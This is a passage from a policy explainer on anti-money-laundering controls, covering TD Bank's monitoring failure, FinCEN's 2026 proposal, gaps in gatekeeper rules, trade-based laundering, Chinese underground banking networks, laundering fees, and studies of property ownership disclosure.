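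Economists have used the leaks to study who wants secrecy. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) matched names from the Panama Papers and a leak at HSBC's Swiss bank with Scandinavian tax and wealth records. It found that the use of offshore arrangements rose steeply with wealth, even within the richest 1 percent. *The Value of Offshore Secrets* (O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume, 2019) found that 397 listed companies with links to the Panama Papers lost about $135 billion in market value after the leak. Investors evidently expected exposure to hurt these companies, but the fall in value doesn't show how much was due to lost tax savings and how much to fear of fines and scandal. Both studies are about tax and corporate secrecy more than laundering, and owning an offshore company is legal in most countries.

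Official consequences can take a decade. In July 2026 New York's financial regulator fined Swedbank $50 million in an investigation that grew out of the Panama Papers. According to Morrison Foerster, Swedbank had withheld information about its dealings with Mossack Fonseca. The penalty was for misleading the regulator, not for the underlying conduct.

### TD Bank

The leaks concern customers that somebody had noticed. TD Bank, a large Canadian bank with a big American business, shows what happens when the software isn't monitoring. In October 2024 its American bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money.

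TD had switched off automatic monitoring for all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries payrolls and bill payments), most cheques and many other transactions. As a result, 92 percent of its transaction volume went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* The unmonitored payments came to about $18.3 trillion. If the 92 percent is a share of the money, the bank screened only about $1.6 trillion.

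If Keller's victims had paid Alder by an ordinary domestic transfer, no rule would have checked the payment, however suspicious it looked. The bank's managers could not have concluded anything from the absence of alerts, and police would have had no reports from the bank in which to look for a pattern.

The reason was largely money. IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* describes a monitoring programme that stayed "effectively static" from 2014 to 2022, although the bank knew of its glaring weaknesses. TD postponed or cancelled improvements to hold costs level, a policy it called a "flat cost paradigm".

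Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023, and five employees helped one of them. That equals less than 0.004 percent of the $18.3 trillion in payments that TD did not monitor, though some of the money may have passed through payments it did monitor. The true amount of criminal money was probably higher, because this total covers only the networks that investigators found.

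TD agreed to pay the Justice Department $1.8 billion, the department's largest penalty ever under the Bank Secrecy Act. Penalties from other agencies brought the total to about $3.1 billion, according to del Castillo's *Feds slap TD Bank with $3.1 billion in fines for money laundering* (2024), more than four times what the three networks moved. TD also accepted an outside monitor and a $434 billion cap on the assets of its American banks, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). The cap may hurt TD more than the fine because it limits growth for as long as it lasts.

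A bank deciding whether to copy TD would also consider how likely it is to be caught. TD's case is only partly reassuring on this, because regulators caught the bank only after the gap had been open for more than six years, even though banks are among the most closely supervised businesses in the country. The Regulatory Review notes that TD's programme had remained adequate on paper.

### The April 2026 proposal

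On 7 April 2026, FinCEN proposed to change how regulators judge anti-money-laundering programmes. Its proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), separates a programme's design from its day-to-day operation. A bank would "establish" a programme by assessing its risks, writing procedures to match, training staff, arranging independent tests and appointing a US-based compliance officer. It would "maintain" the programme by carrying it out in all material respects.

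Regulators could still act against any bank with a badly designed programme. If the design was sound, FinCEN would act only on a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. Banking supervisors would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the agency's director would consider whether the bank gives police highly useful information and whether it uses tools such as AI effectively.

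The proposal focuses less on results than its supporters suggest. It defines an effective programme as one that a bank has properly established and maintained, which tests design and procedure. Results matter mainly when the director decides whether to act. Even then, FinCEN would need to know which reports helped police, and GAO has found that FinCEN's data on this is limited.

The best argument for the change is that the present rules reward the wrong work. Treasury Secretary Bessent has criticised a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation", and FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit payment. French Hill and Warren Davidson (2026), who chair the House Financial Services Committee and its illicit finance subcommittee, welcome a move away from "box checking and low-value reporting". In the earlier example, if missing one launderer cost the bank $100,000 instead of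 $1 million, it would file only when the chance that a client was a launderer exceeded one in 200. The bank would send fewer reports, and a larger share of them would matter. FinCEN also hopes that banks with less to fear from examiners will stop dropping whole categories of lawful customers.

The FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that works on national security, objects to the proposal's "significant or systemic" threshold and doubts that FinCEN can take on a bigger role after reportedly losing 11 percent of its staff last year. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which usually favours lighter regulation, worries that replacing clearer rules with a judgement about whether a programme is "effective" would give regulators more discretion and could leave banks with less certainty.

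The proposal would probably not have protected TD from enforcement. FinCEN gives monitoring systems that miss "material volumes or types of transactions" as an example of a serious failure, and says a programme that exists only on paper is not enough. A bank that leaves out one kind of payment is a harder case. An examiner who found the gap would have to show that it was significant, and FinCEN could query the case before any action, which might let a small gap grow. But the existing rules allow examiners to act on smaller faults, and TD's gap still lasted six years.

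The Federal Reserve did not join the other banking regulators in April but proposed a matching rule in July, which was still only a proposal in late October. If it takes effect, the yearly count of suspicion reports should show whether banks feel freer not to file, but the use of AI agents may push the count up at the same time. An expert quoted by Thomson Reuters expects banks that use agents for this work to file more reports and "not necessarily better" ones.

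## Lawyers, agents and advisers outside the rules

So far Keller has dealt with the bank through her own company. She could also hire a lawyer, who already has a bank account and can hold her money in it.

### The client account

Law firms keep clients' money in a pooled account, which American lawyers often call an escrow account. A home buyer, for example, pays the price into it, and the firm pays the seller when the sale closes. The firm is the bank's customer. Global Witness' *Lowering the Bar* (2016) explains that an American bank has to check the law firm but doesn't have to check the people whose money the firm is moving.

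Suppose Keller's $400,000 arrives in such an account and is paid to a property seller five days later. The same movement in Alder's account would raise an alert, but it looks normal in a property lawyer's account, which routinely receives large sums from strangers and pays them out within days. A New York lawyer told an undercover Global Witness investigator that his bank had twice asked him about incoming money, and had thanked him when he said it was for real estate deals.

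The bank can see from the transfer only that a company called Alder paid a law firm. The arrangement is safe if the lawyer has made the checks that the bank can't. FATF's *Horizontal Review of Gatekeepers’ Technical Compliance Related to Corruption* (2024) warns that each firm in a chain may wrongly assume that the one before it vetted the client. Where lawyers have no duty to vet clients, that assumption is correct only if the individual lawyer chose to do so.

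### Which countries cover which professions

Since 2003, FATF has required countries to put AML duties on four groups of professionals it calls gatekeepers: lawyers and notaries, accountants, estate agents, and the firms that set up and run companies and trusts. They must identify clients, keep records, take extra care with politicians, train staff and report suspicions. For lawyers, the duties cover transactions such as buying property, managing a client's money or forming a company, but not defending somebody in court.

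The 2024 review scored 35 FATF members on whether their laws impose these duties and give supervisors the power to enforce them.

| Score | FATF members |
|---|---|
| 95–100% | Luxembourg, Portugal, Malaysia, Singapore, Türkiye, Iceland, Saudi Arabia, United Kingdom, South Africa, Denmark, Italy, Norway, Spain |
| 80–94% | Finland, Hong Kong, Sweden, Austria, Greece, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, France |
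| 50–79% | Japan, New Zealand, Netherlands, Indonesia, Switzerland, Canada |
| 1–49% | Mexico, Brazil, Israel, South Korea |
| 0% | Australia, China, United States |

The average was 74 percent, but few countries scored near it. The 28 members that scored above 50 percent averaged about 89 percent, while the other seven averaged 17 percent. Those seven produce just over half of the world's GDP. Australia has since changed its law, but the other six still produce nearly half.

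Pressure from FATF does seem to get countries to improve their laws. Iceland, South Africa and Türkiye, the only three members that FATF put on its grey list during the last round of evaluations, all scored 96 percent or more. FATF also found little difference between the four professions. Countries that cover accountants and estate agents nearly always cover lawyers too.

Supervisors' powers, including the power to impose penalties, had the lowest score of any single requirement, at 60 percent. Company service providers scored lowest of the four groups on the duty to identify customers, at 63 percent, although criminals use their services to hide who owns what.

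### The United States

The zero for the United States reflects the lack of a general duty on American professionals to look for money laundering. Laundering is still a crime for them, and lawyers' ethics rules forbid them to help a client commit a crime. But a lawyer, accountant or company service provider who asks no questions has usually broken no federal AML rule, and to convict them of laundering, a prosecutor would have to prove that they knew what was going on. FATF points out that this is harder without AML duties, because the files that would show what the professional knew may not exist.

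Investment advisers, who manage other people's savings, pose a similar problem to law firms. If an adviser pools clients' money in a fund, the fund's bank or broker deals with the fund and may know little about the investors. A 2024 rule would have closed this gap. According to the American law firm Proskauer, the rule defined many advisers as financial institutions, which would have to run AML programmes and file suspicious activity reports. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but in July 2025 the Treasury said it would postpone the rule and reconsider whom it should cover. FinCEN (2025) then moved the date to 1 January 2028.

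The ownership register would not have filled this gap even at its broadest. According to GAO, Congress exempted several categories from the start, including investment advisers, accounting firms and pooled investment funds.

### Buying a house without a mortgage

Keller wants to buy property and can pay for it in full. A buyer who needs a mortgage has to satisfy a lender with AML duties, but a buyer who can pay $2 million outright does not. According to Global Witness, shell companies bought nearly half of the American homes that sold for more than $5 million in the years before its report.

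In the Patriot Act of 2001, Congress required people involved in property closings to set up AML programmes, but in 2002 the Treasury "temporarily" exempted them. The exemption was still in force in 2016, when the Treasury instead began ordering disclosure of the identities of some buyers in Manhattan and Miami.

A national rule followed in August 2024 for homes that a company or trust acquired without a mortgage. Someone involved in the closing had to send FinCEN a report on the property, the seller, and the company or trust, including its direct and indirect beneficial owners, according to McDermott (2026). The rule did not require anyone to decide whether the sale was suspicious. Friends fronting for Keller could have put false names on this form too, but police would have had a record connecting those names to a particular house.

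After a delay, the rule began to apply on 1 March 2026. On 19 March a federal judge in Texas struck it down in *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent*, brought by a firm that handles property closings. The Bank Secrecy Act lets FinCEN demand reports of suspicious transactions, and the judge held that FinCEN had not explained why every purchase without a mortgage is suspicious (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). FinCEN also relied on another provision of the act, but the judge read it as being about procedures.

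Another court accepted the provision that the Texas judge had rejected, and ruled for FinCEN in a case brought by Fidelity, a title insurer, according to Katten, another law firm. FinCEN says in Abstracts, Inc.'s *Updated FinCEN Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that two judges have rejected challenges to the rule. FinCEN appealed against the Texas decision on 11 May, and Fidelity's case is before a different appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief in Fidelity's case in August, arguing that FinCEN lacked the authority and had not properly weighed costs against benefits. The Texas order was still in force in August, so nobody had to file reports under the rule.

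The Treasury is therefore defending in court a register of the people behind house purchases, after abandoning the one for companies. If the appeals courts disagree with each other, the Supreme Court may have to decide.

### Thirteen law firms in New York

A Global Witness investigator posed as an adviser to an African minister of mines to find out how American lawyers respond when someone brings them money that looks corrupt. He phoned 50 New York law firms with experience in protecting private wealth and met 16 lawyers at 13 of them, according to CBS News, which broadcast the secretly filmed meetings.

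The investigator said the minister had received millions of dollars from companies that wanted mining rights. The minister, he said, wanted to buy a Manhattan town house and perhaps a jet and a yacht without his name being linked to the purchases. The investigator spoke of "grey money" or "black money", and in two meetings he said outright that the money came from bribes. In another meeting he compared the minister's salary to a teacher's and then talked about starting with $50 million.

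Lawyers at 12 of the 13 firms suggested holding the assets through anonymous companies or trusts, and lawyers at 11 recommended American companies. Some also suggested having the lawyer open the bank account as trustee, choosing a less demanding bank, or bringing the money in through the law firm's own account. ABA Journal's *Group goes undercover at 13 law firms* reports that 15 of the 16 lawyers offered advice. The other lawyer ended the meeting. A second firm declined by email after its lawyer had made suggestions.

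These were first conversations, and no firm took the investigator on. Every lawyer who made suggestions also said he would need to check further before accepting the minister as a client. We don't know how many would then have turned the minister away. One of the lawyers, who was president of the American Bar Association (ABA) at the time, and a colleague said they would have to be sure no crime had been committed. The two later said they had privately judged the investigator untrustworthy and decided against taking the client. Global Witness puts them in a different category from the other lawyers it named.

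The sample is also small and selective. The 12 firms are about nine in ten of those that gave a meeting, but only about a quarter of those approached. The lower figure is the better guide if some of the 37 firms that gave no meeting were put off by what they heard on the phone. There was no innocent client for comparison. Wealthy people often buy homes through companies for privacy, as the ABA's president pointed out in his meeting, so some lawyers may have been giving their usual advice. The email experiments on company providers are much stronger on both sampling and comparison.

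However, the promise of later checks offers limited reassurance, because a corrupt official can get most of what he needs from a first meeting. He can then take the plan to another firm without mentioning the bribes.

Legal scholars disagreed about whether the lawyers had done anything wrong. Stephen Gillers, whom the ABA president's side consulted, said that nobody expects money-laundering checks at a preliminary meeting. William Simon and John Leubsdorf, whom Global Witness consulted, agreed that the president and his colleague had broken no rule, but concluded that three other lawyers had failed in their duties because they gave advice while making little effort to find out whether the plan was legal. General Counsel News' *Another N.Y. Lawyer Censured After 60 Minutes Sting Report* indicates that at least two of the lawyers were publicly censured after the hidden-camera footage aired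 on national television.

### The argument from confidentiality

American lawyers have lobbied against AML duties for years, arguing mainly that clients must be able to speak freely. A client who fears that his lawyer will report him may hide facts the lawyer needs to advise him properly or talk him out of breaking the law. Canada's Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 2015, when it struck down parts of the country's AML law as they applied to lawyers.

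FATF replies that most of its members have imposed the duties on lawyers and kept legal privilege intact. Global Witness adds that American tax lawyers already have to report certain risky transactions to the tax authority. It also cites World Bank advice that countries can exclude a lawyer's work as a financial go-between from privilege.

Confidentiality is a poor reason for lawyers to refuse to check clients, because asking for a passport and the source of the money reveals nothing to the state. It is a stronger objection to reporting clients in secret, which is a real breach of trust. FATF answers that the duty covers only transactions. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since people also confide in the lawyer handling their house purchase.

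In August 2023 the ABA acted on the first duty by amending Model Rule 1.16 so that lawyers must look into the facts of each representation before accepting it and while it continues. They must refuse or withdraw if the client insists on using their services for a crime or fraud. They still don't have to report anything, and the change binds lawyers only in states whose courts adopt it. The amended rule governs whether a lawyer may represent someone, whereas Simon and Leubsdorf had wanted a clearer ban, under a different rule, on helping prospective clients break the law. The minister's adviser was still a prospective client when he got his suggestions.

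### Does covering a profession change what it does?

FATF's new round has so far graded five of the countries in the 2024 review: Malaysia, Singapore, Italy, Austria and Belgium. All five scored between 88 and 99 percent in the review for their laws on gatekeepers, but only Singapore passed in the new round on how well businesses outside finance apply the controls. FATF also found in its 2022 overview that lawyers were much worse than banks at reporting suspicions.

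Regulation may still make lawyers behave better than lawyers with no duties, but the grades can't settle this because they don't compare the two groups. The email experiments give the idea some support, since company service providers in several countries that regulate them did far better than American ones, which have no such federal duty. But providers in some rich countries with rules also did poorly, which suggests that rules matter mainly when somebody enforces them.

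Enforcement is difficult because there are so many firms. A country may have a few hundred banks but hundreds of thousands of lawyers, accountants and agents, many of them working alone. FATF warns that the riskiest can go unsupervised for years, and that professional bodies may be less able than governments to identify them. The United Kingdom, for example, scored 97 percent in the review but divides the supervision of lawyers and accountants among 22 professional bodies. The tax authority supervises estate agents and firms that belong to none of those bodies. In October 2025 the government announced that the Financial Conduct Authority would become the single supervisor of legal, accounting and company services.

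On 1 July 2026, Australia extended its anti-money-laundering (AML) law to lawyers, accountants, estate agents, and dealers in precious metals and stones. AUSTRAC, the country's AML regulator, expected the number of businesses it regulates to grow from about 19,000 to nearly 100,000 that day. Legl (2026), a company that sells compliance software to law firms, reports that AUSTRAC's chief executive told businesses that "the expectation is compliance, and the alternative is enforcement".

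Australia's regulator now has about five times as many businesses to supervise, and most of the new ones have never filed a report of suspicious activity. Firms had until 29 July to enrol, so the first months provide little evidence of how they behave. Researchers could learn more by sending Australian firms the same test enquiries that others sent before the law changed. The email experiments provide a baseline for company service providers, but there seems to be none for lawyers.

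## Trade-based laundering and underground banking

A lawyer's client account hides whose money is moving, but a bank still sees it move. Keller could also send value abroad by mispricing ordinary goods, or use an underground banker, who would pay her abroad without sending anything across the border.

### Misstated trade

Trade-based laundering uses the sale of goods to disguise or move criminal money. Suppose Alder imports chairs worth $100,000 from a foreign company that Keller secretly controls, and pays an invoice for $130,000. Alder's bank sees a furniture business paying a supplier, and customs officers see a container of chairs. The extra $30,000 is now abroad, with an invoice to explain it. Keller would get the same result if Alder paid for 1,300 chairs and received 1,000, or paid oak prices for pine chairs.

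Customs officers rarely know enough to challenge an importer's declaration. According to the Treasury Department's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, American customs relies on the values importers declare for their goods. The assessment describes a case in which three people were indicted in 2025 over shipments of metal parts from Colombia. Prosecutors allege that half the packages contained gold cylinders, hidden inside the parts and painted over.

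Some trade-based laundering needs no false invoice. FinCEN's August 2025 analysis, *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, describes launderers who use criminal cash to buy phones and other electronics, ship them abroad and resell them. One firm reported a suspected network of electronics companies and thousands of buyers that had charged more than $6 billion to credit cards between 2019 and 2024. The goods and prices can be genuine, in which case even a perfect customs inspection would find nothing wrong.

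### Estimating it from trade statistics

When goods travel from country A to country B, both countries record them. If a trader shows a different invoice at each end, the two records will disagree, and researchers use the disagreement to estimate misstated trade:

Gap = M ÷ (1 + f) − X

X is what A records as exports to B, and M is what B records as imports from A. Countries usually value exports as they leave and imports as they arrive, so import values include freight and insurance. Dividing M by 1 + f removes those costs, where f is their share of the price of the goods.

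Suppose the supplier declares the chairs' true value of $100,000 when they leave. Alder declares $143,000 when they arrive, which is the false invoice plus 10 percent for shipping. Dividing $143,000 by 1.1 to remove shipping gives $130,000, and subtracting $100,000 leaves the hidden $30,000. But Keller controls both companies, so she could show the same false invoice to both countries, and the gap would be zero.

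The method also produces gaps when nobody lied. Say A records $100 million in exports to B, and B records $112 million in imports from A. The gap is $6.7 million if shipping adds 5 percent, $1.8 million if it adds 10 percent, and minus $2.6 million if it adds 15 percent. The true shipping rate depends on the route and the cargo, since shipping adds far more to the price of cement than to the price of phones, but researchers often have to apply one rate to all goods.

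Timing causes another error. If $4 million of goods leave A in late December and arrive in B in January, A counts them in one year and B in the next. Shipments from the previous December roughly cancel this out when trade is steady, but not when it is growing or shrinking.

Goods that pass through a third country can produce much larger errors. Suppose A sells $30 million of goods to a merchant in a port city, who sends them on to B. A may record an export to the port city, while B records an import from A because the goods were made there. B's recorded imports from A would then be $30 million higher than A's recorded exports to B, and the port city's recorded imports from A would be $30 million lower than A's recorded exports to the port city. A researcher who adds up only the positive gaps would count $30 million of honest trade as hidden money.

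Even a real misstatement may be unrelated to laundering. Treasury describes an Indonesian jewellery company charged with evading more than $86 million in American duties on $1.2 billion of imports. It allegedly sent jewellery through Jordan, which has a trade agreement with the United States, and claimed to have made it there. Other traders misstate prices to avoid tax or currency controls. The gap can therefore be far above or far below the amount of laundering, and nobody can tell which from the gap alone. It is more useful for choosing which goods and routes to inspect.

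### Paying out from another pool

Suppose a worker in Chicago wants to send $500 to his mother in Manila. He hands the cash to a shopkeeper, who messages a partner there, and the partner gives the mother $490 worth of pesos from his own till. The shopkeeper now owes his partner money. They can clear the debt when someone in Manila wants to send money to someone in Chicago.

American officials call this an informal value transfer system. FinCEN (2025) notes that such systems are not inherently criminal, although anyone who runs a money transfer business in the United States must register with the agency. Migrants use them where banks are scarce. Criminals can also use them to move money without a bank, which leaves no bank record of an international transfer.

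FinCEN's advisory describes how Chinese networks do this with three pools of money. In the example below, which uses invented sums, a drug trafficker has $10,000 in cash in Chicago and wants pesos in Mexico. A family in China wants dollars for their daughter's tuition in Chicago, and a Mexican importer has to pay a supplier in China.

| Country | Paid to the network | Paid out by the network |
|---|---|---|
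| United States | $10,000 in cash from the trafficker | $10,000 to the daughter |
| China | Renminbi worth $10,800 from the family | Renminbi worth $10,800 to the importer's supplier |
| Mexico | Pesos worth $10,800 from the importer | Pesos worth $9,800 to the cartel |

Each payment stays inside one country, and the family doesn't need to know where the dollars came from. The network earns $1,000, of which $200 comes from the trafficker and $800 from the family, which pays that much because it can't easily get the dollars any other way.

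The network can hand the cash in Chicago straight to the buyer, but if the buyer wants a cheque or a transfer, somebody has to deposit it first. Networks recruit people for this, often students whose visas restrict them from working. Treasury reports that some recruits run dozens of accounts under false names and may not try to avoid being reported. If a bank closes such an account, it normally sends the holder the balance.

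### Why there are buyers for the cash

China tightened its capital controls, the limits on moving money out of the country, in 2016 after a surge in outflows. A citizen may convert only about $50,000 a year into foreign currency, so moving $600,000 would take twelve years of allowances. Sending renminbi abroad directly requires approval. FinCEN says people living in China are generally not allowed to buy American property. Much of the money that leaves despite these controls is ordinary savings, though some belongs to people avoiding tax or corruption inquiries.

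Mexico created the matching supply of dollars when it limited cash dollar deposits in 2010 to hinder the cartels. The limit was generally $4,000 a month for an individual, so it would take 250 people to deposit $1 million in a month. This made it harder for cartels to bank their dollars at home, so they looked for launderers operating in the United States. The rule seems to have worked within Mexico's banks, but it also sent the Chinese networks new clients.

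### How much money the networks move

In its 2026 assessment, Treasury calls Chinese networks the dominant professional launderers for drug traffickers and other international criminal groups. The figure officials cite most often comes from FinCEN's August 2025 analysis of 137,153 reports filed from 2020 to 2024, which described about $312 billion in suspicious activity.

FinCEN chose these reports by looking for people with Chinese passports and for keywords that suggested a laundering network, then removed false positives. This method could include a student whose parents broke China's currency rules to pay her rent, and it would miss a network that used only American couriers. As with the FinCEN Files, the total includes lawful payments and may count some money twice. It also includes payments that were only attempted. The average report covered $2.3 million and the median only about $86,000,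 so a small share of the reports must account for most of the total.

The payment types also make it hard to treat the $312 billion as drug money. Drug sales mostly produce cash, but reports mentioning cash deposits covered about $33 billion, roughly a tenth of the total. Reports involving real estate covered $53.7 billion. Only 512 reports, covering $9.7 billion, used the term "trade-based money laundering", although FinCEN saw signs of it in others. Banks probably miss a lot of trade-based laundering because they see the payments but not the goods.

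A narrower count includes only reports that banks themselves linked to these networks. FinCEN asked banks to mark such reports with a keyword starting in August 2025, and within months it had received over 500, covering about $7.1 billion.

Court cases involve much smaller sums but provide better evidence of crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2026) describes five sets of charges:

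- Da Ying Sze pleaded guilty in 2022 over a $653 million conspiracy that used shell companies and bribed bank employees, and which contributed to the case against TD Bank.
- Members of another network pleaded guilty in 2025 to laundering over $92 million, partly through shell companies' accounts.
- Prosecutors in California charged 24 people in 2024 in a case in which more than $50 million reportedly moved between the Sinaloa cartel and a Chinese network.
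- Prosecutors in New York and Georgia have charged Zhi Dong Zhang over $77 million and about $20 million respectively. The Georgia case alleges that he used 150 companies and 170 bank accounts.

These examples total just under $900 million, or 0.3 percent of $312 billion. The full total for prosecutions must be higher. If the Georgia allegations are true, each account handled about $118,000 on average, and the network got past both company-formation and bank checks well over a hundred times.

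According to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, its investigators opened more than 600 cases involving China in fiscal 2023, over 1,000 percent more than in 2019. That count includes cases about chemicals for making fentanyl as well as money, and the increase may partly reflect more attention from investigators. In Britain, a researcher quoted in The Times' *Chinese state-linked gangs ‘using students to launder money in UK’* (2025) estimates that the networks launder at least hundreds of millions of pounds from organised crime, while the few prosecutions have concerned tens of millions. *Flying Money, Hidden Threat*, from the organised crime research programme SOC ACE, found no public evidence that the Chinese state directs the networks in Europe and North America, although the Times headline calls the gangs state-linked.

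Governments can also act against the institutions involved. In June 2025 FinCEN named three Mexican financial firms as money-laundering concerns under a new fentanyl law, and all three eventually closed.

### What launderers charge

If controls make laundering riskier, launderers should charge more for it. Their fees would then measure how well the controls work, without an estimate of the total amount of criminal money. *Name Your Price* (Nazzari and Favarin, 2026) collected fees from 88 large American criminal cases between 2007 and 2024. The median fee was 8 percent of the money laundered. An earlier version of the paper, with 90 cases, put it at 9 percent.

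Witnesses before Congress gave lower figures for Chinese networks in 2023. Mavrellis (2023) said that these networks charged at most 6 percent and sometimes nothing, while other launderers might charge 10 to 15 percent. Urben (2023), a former supervisor at the Drug Enforcement Administration, put their fee at 1 to 2 percent, with immediate delivery abroad. An ICE bulletin repeats an example from Treasury's 2022 assessment in which the commission was 2 percent.

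| Service | Fee | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All professional launderers, US cases | 8% (median) | Nazzari and Favarin |
| Drug money, US cases | 7% (median) | Nazzari and Favarin |
| Fraud, US cases | 7% (median) | Nazzari and Favarin |
| Cybercrime, US cases | 26% (median) | Nazzari and Favarin |
| Launderers outside the Chinese networks | 10–15% | Mavrellis |
| Chinese networks | 0–6% | Mavrellis |
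| Chinese networks | 1–2% | Urben |

At the median for fraud, Keller would pay $140,000 to launder her $2 million. But these fees may cover different services. *The money laundering market* (Ferwerda, 2026) distinguishes a single step, such as carrying cash over a border, from a complete cycle that ends with money its owner can explain. In one of its examples, launderers moved Italian drug cash to Germany and then banked it as the takings of a car wash. Moving the cash was a crime, but only the car wash made its source look legal.

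Ferwerda suggests that drug money might need four laundering steps at 7 percent each. If each launderer takes the fee from what the last one left, the owner keeps 0.93⁴, or about 75 percent, and pays about 25 percent in total. That is almost the same as the fee for laundering cybercrime proceeds, which may already cover a whole cycle. Underground banking is also only one step. It would move Keller's money abroad, but she would still need a cover story when a bank there asked where the money came from.

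Laundering can also involve costs beyond the fee. If Keller passed off $2 million as an American company's profits, she would owe $420,000 in federal tax (21 percent) on top of any launderer's fee.

A high fee doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Criminals can't easily compare prices, and they need the service if they want to spend large sums, so a launderer with no visible rivals can charge more. Ferwerda thinks underground banking is one of the more competitive parts of the market, along with cryptocurrency laundering, which Chinese networks also increasingly use. He cites a Dutch study of 198 people who helped launder money, in which only underground bankers and estate agents had much contact with others in their trade.

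The low fees at Chinese networks are equally hard to interpret, because the currency buyers pay most of the cost. According to the Congressional Research Service, Treasury has found that these networks will pay the client even if police seize the cash. In the $10,000 example, the network pays out $9,800 and gets $10,800 if the cash gets through. It could lose about 9 percent of the cash to police and still break even, so the trafficker's 2 percent fee is far too low as an upper limit on the seizure rate.

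There is little evidence on how laundering prices have changed over time. In 2006, Levi and Reuter wrote that the effect of the controls on prices was known only from anecdotes. The 88 American cases are pooled over 18 years, so their median can't show whether fees rose or fell. Nazzari and Reuter found no evidence that laundering had become more expensive by 2025. The testimony about Chinese networks suggests that moving drug cash out of the United States has become cheaper, perhaps much cheaper, but China's currency rules explain much of that. If China lifted them, the networks would lose many of their buyers, and the cartels would probably have to pay more even if AML rules stayed the same.

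## Evidence that tighter controls change behaviour

Seizure totals and launderers' fees don't show how many people a rule deters, such as a corrupt official who decides not to buy a London flat. Researchers estimate this by comparing behaviour before and after a rule changes, ideally alongside a similar group that the rule doesn't cover. If purchases fall by 30 percent among companies the rule covers and by 10 percent among other companies, the rule probably caused about 20 percentage points of the drop.

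Even a clean result doesn't show where the money went. The official may have left his bribes in the bank, bought in Dubai instead, or bought the same flat in a cousin's name, and a count of London flats bought by companies would be the same in all three cases.

### American homes bought without a mortgage

In January 2016 FinCEN ordered title insurers, which insure buyers against defects in a property's ownership, to report who was behind certain companies that bought homes without a mortgage. The orders applied from March to purchases above $3 million in Manhattan and above $1 million in Miami-Dade. By November 2018 they covered 22 counties, all with a $300,000 threshold.

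Hundtofte and Rantala (2018), in *Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets*, concluded that company purchases without a mortgage fell by about 70 percent after the orders. The drop probably comes from a coding error. If it were real, it would be the strongest evidence anywhere that disclosure drives out hidden money. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, used the same Zillow database and found that the code for buyer type was blank for 46 percent of corporate buyers but less than 1 percent of individuals. Blanks also became much more common from 2016. Hundtofte and Rantala used this code to identify companies and left out records where it was blank. If companies bought 100 homes every month and the data supplier stopped coding 60 of them in mid-2016, the count would drop by 60 percent even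 though purchases stayed the same.

Collin and colleagues identified companies by words such as "LLC" in their names. They compared 18 counties under the orders with counties not yet covered, and estimated that company purchases without a mortgage fell by about 4 percent. The margin of error runs from a fall of 18 percent to a rise of 12 percent. Only four of their 144 versions of the analysis gave a statistically significant result.

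They also found little sign that buyers were dodging the orders. Sale prices in New York bunch just below $1 million, where a tax begins, but company purchases did not bunch below FinCEN's thresholds. Buyers didn't switch to trusts, which the orders didn't cover. In Miami and Manhattan, purchases by newly formed companies did fall by about 30 percent after the first order, but so did ordinary purchases with mortgages, so a local slowdown is the more likely cause.

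The study is good evidence against a 70 percent fall but poor evidence about a small one. *The Mystery of Anonymous Investment in US Real Estate* (2024) repeats an estimate that criminals laundered at least $2.3 billion through American property from 2015 to 2020. Companies spent $183 billion buying homes without a mortgage in the covered counties from 2015 to 2019, so if the orders had stopped all $2.3 billion, that spending would have fallen by about 1 percent, which this method can't detect.

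Collin and colleagues think the true amount is much larger, partly because 37 percent of the insurers' reports named someone who also appeared in a bank's suspicion report. Banks file so many suspicion reports that this overlap proves little. Their evidence that enforcement was weak is more convincing. In the first three years, FinCEN examined one of 29 title companies, and it did not systematically contact police agencies for more than two years. As of 2020, officials knew of no property that the government had seized because of a report.

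### Foreign companies that own British property

In *The End of Londongrad?* (2025), Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi found a clearer effect from Britain's 2022 register of foreign companies that own property. They compared companies from 53 tax havens with companies from 81 other places, month by month from 2020 to 2023, because they reasoned that buyers from havens had more secrecy to lose. They registered their plan before analysing any data from after the law's announcement, which made it harder to pick a flattering result.

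After February 2022, companies from the average haven bought 3.6 fewer properties a month, worth £4.8 million, than expected from the comparison. Across all the havens, the estimated drop is about £255 million a month, roughly a fifth of what foreign companies had been spending. Most of it comes from Guernsey, Jersey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands. Without them, the estimate falls to £25 million a month but remains statistically significant.

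The government revived the law in the week that Russia invaded Ukraine, and sanctions and a falling rouble would have cut Russian purchases anyway. Collin and colleagues therefore removed the havens most popular with Russians from the analysis one at a time, and on most measures the fall stayed significant until they had removed ten or more. Purchases also kept falling after August 2022, when foreign companies first had to register to get legal title to a property. Both checks suggest that the register had an effect of its own, though nobody can say exactly how much of the £255 million it explains.

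Some of this money surely went elsewhere. The researchers checked whether suspicious-looking British companies bought more in the areas that haven buyers had favoured. Most measures showed no change, though the number of transactions rose slightly under one definition. The researchers could not detect buyers who switched to a relative's name, and they mention that Russians may have preferred Dubai.

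Most people who already owned property through havens kept it, and the number of properties held that way fell only from about 179,000 to 173,000. They could keep it partly because they could still hide their identities. Among haven companies that filed ownership details, 73 percent could be traced to a named individual or a British company. Once Collin and colleagues removed suspected nominees, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 65 percent for companies from other places. The 42 percent is probably too low, because the researchers counted anyone with an address in a haven as a nominee, including real residents of Jersey. Even so, the havens with the fewest visible owners tended to lose the fewest properties, as one would expect if nominees and trusts made selling unnecessary.

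### Scottish limited partnerships

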